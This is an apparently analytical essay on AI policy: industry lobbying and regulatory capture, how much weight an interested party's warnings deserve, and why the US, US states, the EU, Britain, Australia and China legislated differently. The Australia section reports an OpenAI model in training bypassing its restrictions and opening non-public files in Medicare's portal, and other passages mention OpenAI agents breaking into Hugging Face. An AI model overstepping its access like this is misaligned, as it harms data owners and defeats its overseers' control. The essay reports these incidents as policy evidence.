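*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three co-authors, is the most systematic attempt so far to describe capture in American AI policy. The researchers interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that puts too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. They focused mostly on Carpenter's kind of capture and less on the barriers to entry that worry Sacks.

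Fifteen of the 17 experts interviewed named agenda-setting, in which companies influence which issues policymakers discuss. Thirteen named direct advocacy, 10 named industry's influence over academics, and nine named control of information. Seven mentioned officials' deference to prestigious companies, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

The study records what informed people believe, not how often companies succeed. It also relies on only seventeen interviews, which took place before any state had passed a frontier AI law. But its emphasis on agenda-setting is plausible, and spending totals miss that form of influence. Fatima Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, for example, that OpenAI published its blueprint for federal law the day after a White House order on AI, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

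### Lobbying, election and charity money

Anthropic reported spending $720,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and roughly $3 million in 2025. Mother Jones reports that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. By comparison, Meta reported about $24 million for 2024. Lobbying reports list the subjects a company raised but not the positions it took. Some of the spending was also unrelated to safety. According to Mother Jones, the $90,000 or more that Anthropic spent in California over the past year went to promoting data centres.

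Election spending is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote the bootleggers essay, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group chose Bores as its first target. Meta put $65 million into groups of its own and then took back $25 million, according to a post by the reporter Teddy Schleifer that Mowshowitz quotes. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

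Even after the refund, Meta's $40 million was twice Anthropic's gift, and Leading the Future's total was more than six times that gift. These sums were raised or promised, and Meta's refund shows that they can differ greatly from what groups finally spend. But so far, the companies and investors who oppose strict rules have evidently contributed much more than the one large developer that has funded the other side.

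Safety advocates have rich donors too. By the researcher Stephen McAleese's count, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) had spent about $336 million on AI safety by mid-2023, much of it on research. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network.

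The American Conservative claims that Open Philanthropy also helps fund METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, but gives no amount. It adds that the foundation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. OpenAI pursued similar suspicions in court in 2025, when it subpoenaed Calvin during its lawsuit with Elon Musk and asked about Encode's funding and its work on SB 53. Encode denied that Musk was funding it.

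Donors usually pick organisations that already agree with them, so recipients often held their views before they received a grant. Recipients also sometimes criticise their donors. Brad Carson, who helps lead the Public First groups, also co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation. Eight months after Anthropic's $20 million gift, Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised Anthropic's draft for letting developers write and loosen their own standards, Exame reports. A foundation can still shape a debate by deciding which organisations can hire staff.

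### What a motive can establish

A motive tells listeners how much to learn from what someone says. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. (All the numbers here are invented.) An expert with nothing to gain would warn about 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones. After that expert's warning, the chance that the model is dangerous is

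(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50 per cent.

A listener might start out thinking that a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. If a company that profits from alarm warns about 90 per cent of dangerous models and 60 per cent of safe ones, its warning should raise that estimate only to 27 per cent. If the company would issue the same warning whatever the facts, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent. The company's motive doesn't make the model any safer, and a warning should lower the estimate only if the company warns more often about safe models than about dangerous ones.

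The same arithmetic applies to people who profit when the public isn't worried about AI. A disinterested expert's reassurance would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 to about 6 per cent. If a chipmaker would reassure the public about 90 per cent of safe models and 60 per cent of dangerous ones, its reassurance lowers the chance only to 14 per cent. Huang sells the chips on which developers train their models, so slower development would probably reduce his sales. LeCun's new company is betting on a rival to language models. In November 2025 *The New York Times* counted at least 449 companies with ties to AI among Sacks's investments, though Sacks denied any conflict of interest. Andreessen's distinction between Baptists and bootleggers also fits his own side, which includes people who sincerely value the freedom to invent (the Baptists) and investors who would rather not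 pay for audits (the bootleggers).

Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. In May 2025, Sacks said that he suspected Anthropic of a hidden agenda and that companies were exaggerating the risk of loss of control, but he also called that risk a legitimate worry. This concession is more informative than his suspicion of Anthropic. The Hugging Face attack is a stronger case because OpenAI, which had good reason to play it down, published much the same facts as METR, so readers don't have to trust METR's donors to believe that it happened.

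If an interested party wrote the first draft of a bill, legislators should consider its motives by looking hardest at the clauses that affect its own costs and asking whether someone with no stake would have written them. A neutral drafter might well have wanted a judge to approve shutdowns, given how the administration had treated Anthropic. But a neutral drafter seems less likely to have left out licences for evaluators whom the developers would pay, or to have overridden three states' laws in exchange for powers that officials could seldom use. These objections are to the bill's text, so they would be equally valid if a university had written it.

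Regulatory capture doesn't require bad motives or planning. Westover and Sheffield, who doubt that regulators can tell which models are dangerous, warn that even Amodei's November proposals could end in "safety-washing or regulatory capture". Regulators who can't judge a model themselves will depend on its developer for information, and the rules may come to serve the developers.

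## Why governments have chosen differently

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States, China, Britain and Australia were among them. Since then their officials have had access to much the same expert advice, including the International AI Safety Reports, but have made very different decisions about the law.

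Officials may have believed different experts, worried to different degrees about economic rivals, or responded to voters and incidents at home. A government can also want a law but lack the votes to pass it, so the outcome depends partly on who can block it.

### Washington's reasons for staying voluntary

The Trump administration has usually given competition as its reason for favouring lighter AI regulation. In *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, Andrews describes the July 2025 plan as part of a shift towards American dominance in AI amid competition from China. In an executive order that December, quoted by PJ Media (2026), Trump said that "to win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

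White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* reports that Republicans were giving several reasons by September 2026. David Sacks called the idea of human extinction a hoax and said existing rules hold companies responsible. Vice President JD Vance objected to a "one-world governance structure" and said anyone building Frankenstein should stop. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that handles AI bills, said it was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit America and expect China to follow.

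Better evidence of danger might persuade Sacks, but it wouldn't address Guthrie's worry about China. That worry evidently doesn't rule out every binding law, since Guthrie also said that Congress had to work out the proper guardrails, and his committee was considering outside testing.

The administration's chip policy makes its argument about China harder to accept. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the following May officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. KSL reports that Mitt Romney, a former Republican senator, complained that the country had skipped safeguards to stay ahead of China and then sold China the chips it would need to get ahead. The two policies could be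 consistent if, as Nvidia claims, refusing to sell only helps Huawei. But if the government thought a few weeks of testing would endanger America's lead, it would more naturally have restricted the chips first.

In November Trump said he had agreed to "joint guardrails" with China, without specifying any. If they do limit both countries, much of Guthrie's objection no longer applies.

### The attempt to stop the states

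Bills are easy to block in Congress. Most need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, plus a House majority and the president's signature. These requirements have kept Congress from making safeguards mandatory, but they have also kept the administration from overriding the states that did.

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump then turned to an executive order, which he revised after opposition that included some Republicans (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The final order set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

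In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law pre-empting state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", as Reason (2026) reports. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which existing federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures was a statute.

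Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a milder replacement based on notifying people. According to EPIC, the replacement removed important testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but they may not have been the main cause, since legislators had already postponed the original law once.

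### Two federal bills

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most serious attempt at a compromise. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They offered companies a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and offered people worried about safety a set of federal duties.

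Those duties were stricter than the states' in some respects. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the maximum penalty would have been $1 million per day, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that large developers would have undergone audits twice a year. Illinois requires one a year. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would enforce the federal standards.

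House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it too. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the pre-emption a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from dealing with new harms. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the freeze in court to challenge other state measures. The draft exempted laws on how people use AI, but a company could argue that a rule about use really regulates development.

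Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Obernolte said it would give developers "clear rules of the road", and the sponsors present uniform national standards in their summary as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a further revision with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

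Suppose Illinois wanted to add two duties next year: a 60-day wait before a developer uses a new model to build the next one, and an audit every three months. The June draft would have blocked both until the freeze ended. The July bill would block the audits but presumably not the wait, which isn't in any of its three areas. The November version would allow both if they were judged more protective than the federal law, but it is still unclear who would decide that.

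The bills have stalled because the two sides want incompatible things from pre-emption. The industry would benefit most from a national law that blocks stricter state laws, but safety groups object to that. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's floor satisfies more of these groups, but that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of November and she may go ahead without him. Matt Schruers, head of the tech trade group CCIA, says the real question is whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), and a federal floor wouldn't guarantee one.

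CCIA estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends mostly on CCIA's assumption that state laws slow adoption considerably.

House Republicans hope to pass Obernolte's summer bill before they lose their majority on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would give CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, nearly seven times its current budget.

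Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been discussing requiring government approval before companies launch certain models, even though Cruz had championed the ten-year moratorium.

### Why the states could act

A state needs only the approval of its own legislature and governor to require AI safeguards. Democrats controlled both in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their laws, but party control explains less than it appears to, since nobody in the Illinois House voted against SB 315.

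In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a bill with the same two size thresholds as California's. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which went no further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Primary voters have many reasons for their choice, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't stop him from winning. He plans to bring the bill back.

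Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep regulating deepfakes, fraud, children's safety and similar issues. His bill covers catastrophic risk because Congress hasn't acted. Some state legislators would therefore probably accept a federal frontier AI law if it were strong enough and didn't limit states' other powers.

### What January may change

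Democrats will hold at least 259 of the House's 435 seats and 56 in the Senate. This will let them choose committee chairs, decide which bills get a vote, and compel company heads to testify and hand over documents. Passing a law will be much harder, because even a bill that every Democrat supports will need four Republican senators to end debate. If Trump vetoes it, an override will take two-thirds of each house, or every Democrat plus 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

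Trump might sign a bill that gave companies enough relief from state laws, but Trahan's revision moves away from such a bargain. Democrats also disagree about how far to go. Trahan wants disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, while Representative Greg Casar wants to pause frontier development. Some prospective committee chairs were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their jurisdiction.

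In an NBC exit poll from the election, more than half of respondents said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But data centres raise electricity bills and take up land, so the poll doesn't show how many people voted on model safety. A new House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members, and one of its three co-chairs is a Republican. This is encouraging for a compromise, but the caucus is far too small to override a veto.

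Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. Democrats won full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships. If several of those states pass frontier AI laws in 2027, companies will have more reason to want a federal law, and safety groups will have more to lose if a federal law overrides state laws.

### Europe: early law, late standards

The European Commission said it proposed the AI Act in 2021 mainly to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights and to prevent separate national laws from dividing the single market. American opponents of state AI laws also object to separate laws dividing a market, but they use this concern to argue for blocking regulation.

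In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding EU rules for general-purpose models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. France and Germany both had promising AI companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Blocking the law would have taken at least four countries with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. The three had about 47 per cent but were one country short. They settled for a compromise that put the heavier duties only on models with systemic risk.

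The postponement concerned a different part of the act, the duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, most of which were due to take effect in August 2026. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and several countries had not appointed the necessary authorities. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also cover general-purpose models. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed delaying only some of the rules, as part of a campaign to cut the cost of regulation. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in a 2024 report that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in productivity and technology.

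The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised pictures of real women and children.

The delay supports the claim that legislators can set duties before anyone knows how to meet them. It is only weak evidence that Europe regrets regulating frontier models, because it left the duties of frontier developers in place, and the Commission gained the power to fine those developers six days after the postponement took effect.

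### Britain: a promise without a bill

Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and set up the first government institute to test frontier models. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. It won a large majority in the House of Commons, and the House of Lords can usually delay a bill by only about a year, so nobody outside the government could have stopped such a bill.

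In the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans, the government promised to seek "appropriate legislation", but no bill followed. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Musicians, publishers and many members of the Lords wanted to stop developers from training models on creative work without permission, and ministers then began to speak of a single, larger bill that would also cover copyright. Campaigners could have used a short bill on frontier safety to propose copyright amendments.

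The testing institute may also make a law seem less urgent. Developers let it examine some models before release, which gives ministers part of what a law would require. But this access is voluntary, and a company could withdraw it if the results were too embarrassing.

The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Ministers have to reply to the committee, but they don't have to follow its recommendations.

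### Australia: guardrails shelved, then revived

Australia reversed its position twice in just over two years under the same prime minister. In September 2024, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings because its consultations had shown that the existing system was "not fit for purpose". Ed Husic, then the industry minister, cited public demand in the department's announcement: "Australians want stronger protections on AI, we've heard that, we've listened."

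Labor won the election of May 2025, and Husic lost his post. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, urged the government to pause the guardrails until it had checked existing law for gaps. The Commission expected AI to add about A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. Region (2025) reports that Husic's successor, Tim Ayres, put the guardrails on hold in December. The new National AI Plan relied on existing laws and a safety institute, though in *Keep Australians safe* the department promised that the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed.

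On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model in training was researching public medical spending when it bypassed its restrictions and entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It opened a section containing non-public files. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September through a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The company's review found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, and the files it took have since become public.

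On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a safety regulator and binding rules for frontier companies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials would also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor but thought a similar one elsewhere could be more serious. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) notes that it wasn't clear whether OpenAI had broken any Australian law, which was an argument for changing the law.

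The Australian government was already preparing AI laws for 2027 and had taken a tougher tone on regulation before the breach became public, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). But the breach probably affected what the laws would cover. The 2024 proposal was mainly about high-risk uses, whereas the rules announced in 2026 are for frontier developers and include rapid reporting of misaligned behaviour.

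The government also went further than its own review, which recommended only that ministers "consider" making reporting mandatory, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese could safely commit to mandatory reporting because both OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The independent evaluations and the possible criminal offence are more likely to meet resistance, and the government doesn't plan to introduce its bill until next year.

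### China: binding rules for a different purpose

China has had binding AI rules for longer than most of the other countries discussed here. It began regulating the algorithms that recommend content to users in 2022, deepfakes in January 2023, public chatbots in August 2023, and the labelling of AI-generated material in September 2025. The *South China Morning Post* reported that rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration, the main internet regulator, can issue such rules jointly with other ministries and does not need a vote in the legislature.

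The stated purposes of the 2023 chatbot rules are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect citizens' rights. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate material that incites people to overthrow the state. The government deals with loss of control mostly in a safety framework that is not legally binding.

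Chinese officials also weigh economic growth. The first draft of the chatbot rules, in April 2023, required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version requires only effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts in-house models, which would have included the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. The legislature left a general AI law out of its plans for 2025.

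### Experts, rivals and voters

The table shows how well each explanation fits the main decisions.

| Decision | Believed different experts | Feared economic rivals | Responded to voters or incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government keeps safeguards voluntary | Partly | Partly | No |
| California, New York and Illinois legislate | Partly | No | Partly |
| EU adds rules for general-purpose models | No | No | Partly, after ChatGPT appeared |
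| EU postpones high-risk duties | No | Partly | No |
| Britain produces no bill | No | Partly | No |
| Australia shelves its guardrails | No | Partly | No |
| Australia announces binding rules | No | No | Yes |
| China regulates content and labelling | No | No | No |

Differences over which experts to believe explain little of why governments' policies differ. British ministers have some of the world's best official advice on frontier AI but no frontier AI law. Australian ministers changed course twice, although expert opinion had not reversed. The explanation fits Trump and Sacks better, since both reject the warnings outright. But politicians can also choose a policy first and then quote the experts who support it. California is the clearest case of advice coming first, since Governor Newsom signed SB 53 only after his working group had reported.

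Officials most often blame delay on economic rivalry, and it probably did influence Europe's postponement. But rivalry doesn't explain why California legislated first, since it is home to most of the leading American developers and so had more to lose than any other state. California may have thought that SB 53 was too mild to drive anyone away. Nor does rivalry explain why Australia waited, since it has no frontier developer to protect. Australia's worry in 2025 was about losing the benefits of using AI. Britain fits the explanation only if "rivalry" includes the wish to please the United States and attract American investment.

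Public support can't be enough by itself to make governments regulate AI, because most people favour regulation nearly everywhere that pollsters have asked, yet governments have chosen differently. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 per cent of the British public said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI. Incidents have led to regulation more reliably, but they weren't necessary. California, New York and Illinois had all passed their frontier AI laws before anyone outside OpenAI knew about its agents' attacks.

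China's content rules fit none of the three explanations, because their main purpose is to control information, a goal the Chinese government had long before chatbots. Illinois is also difficult to explain. Its legislators had access to the same experts as Congress and had seen no major incident, and its Republicans were willing to pass a kind of law that the White House was fighting in Utah. The most likely reason is that the law had few drawbacks for them and nobody in Springfield who could block it wanted to. In Washington, either a minority of senators or the president can block a bill.

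Britain and Australia are the closest to a fair comparison. Both have Labour governments, parliamentary systems and close ties to the United States. Both proposed binding rules in 2024 and then put them off, partly for economic reasons. Australia revived its plans in the year an AI agent broke into its health service's website. Britain has had no comparable public incident and did not revive its plans. The incident may not be the whole explanation, since Britain also has more to lose because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Australian bill will be a further test, because by the time Parliament votes, public anger about the Medicare breach will have faded and the companies will have had months to argue for a weaker law.
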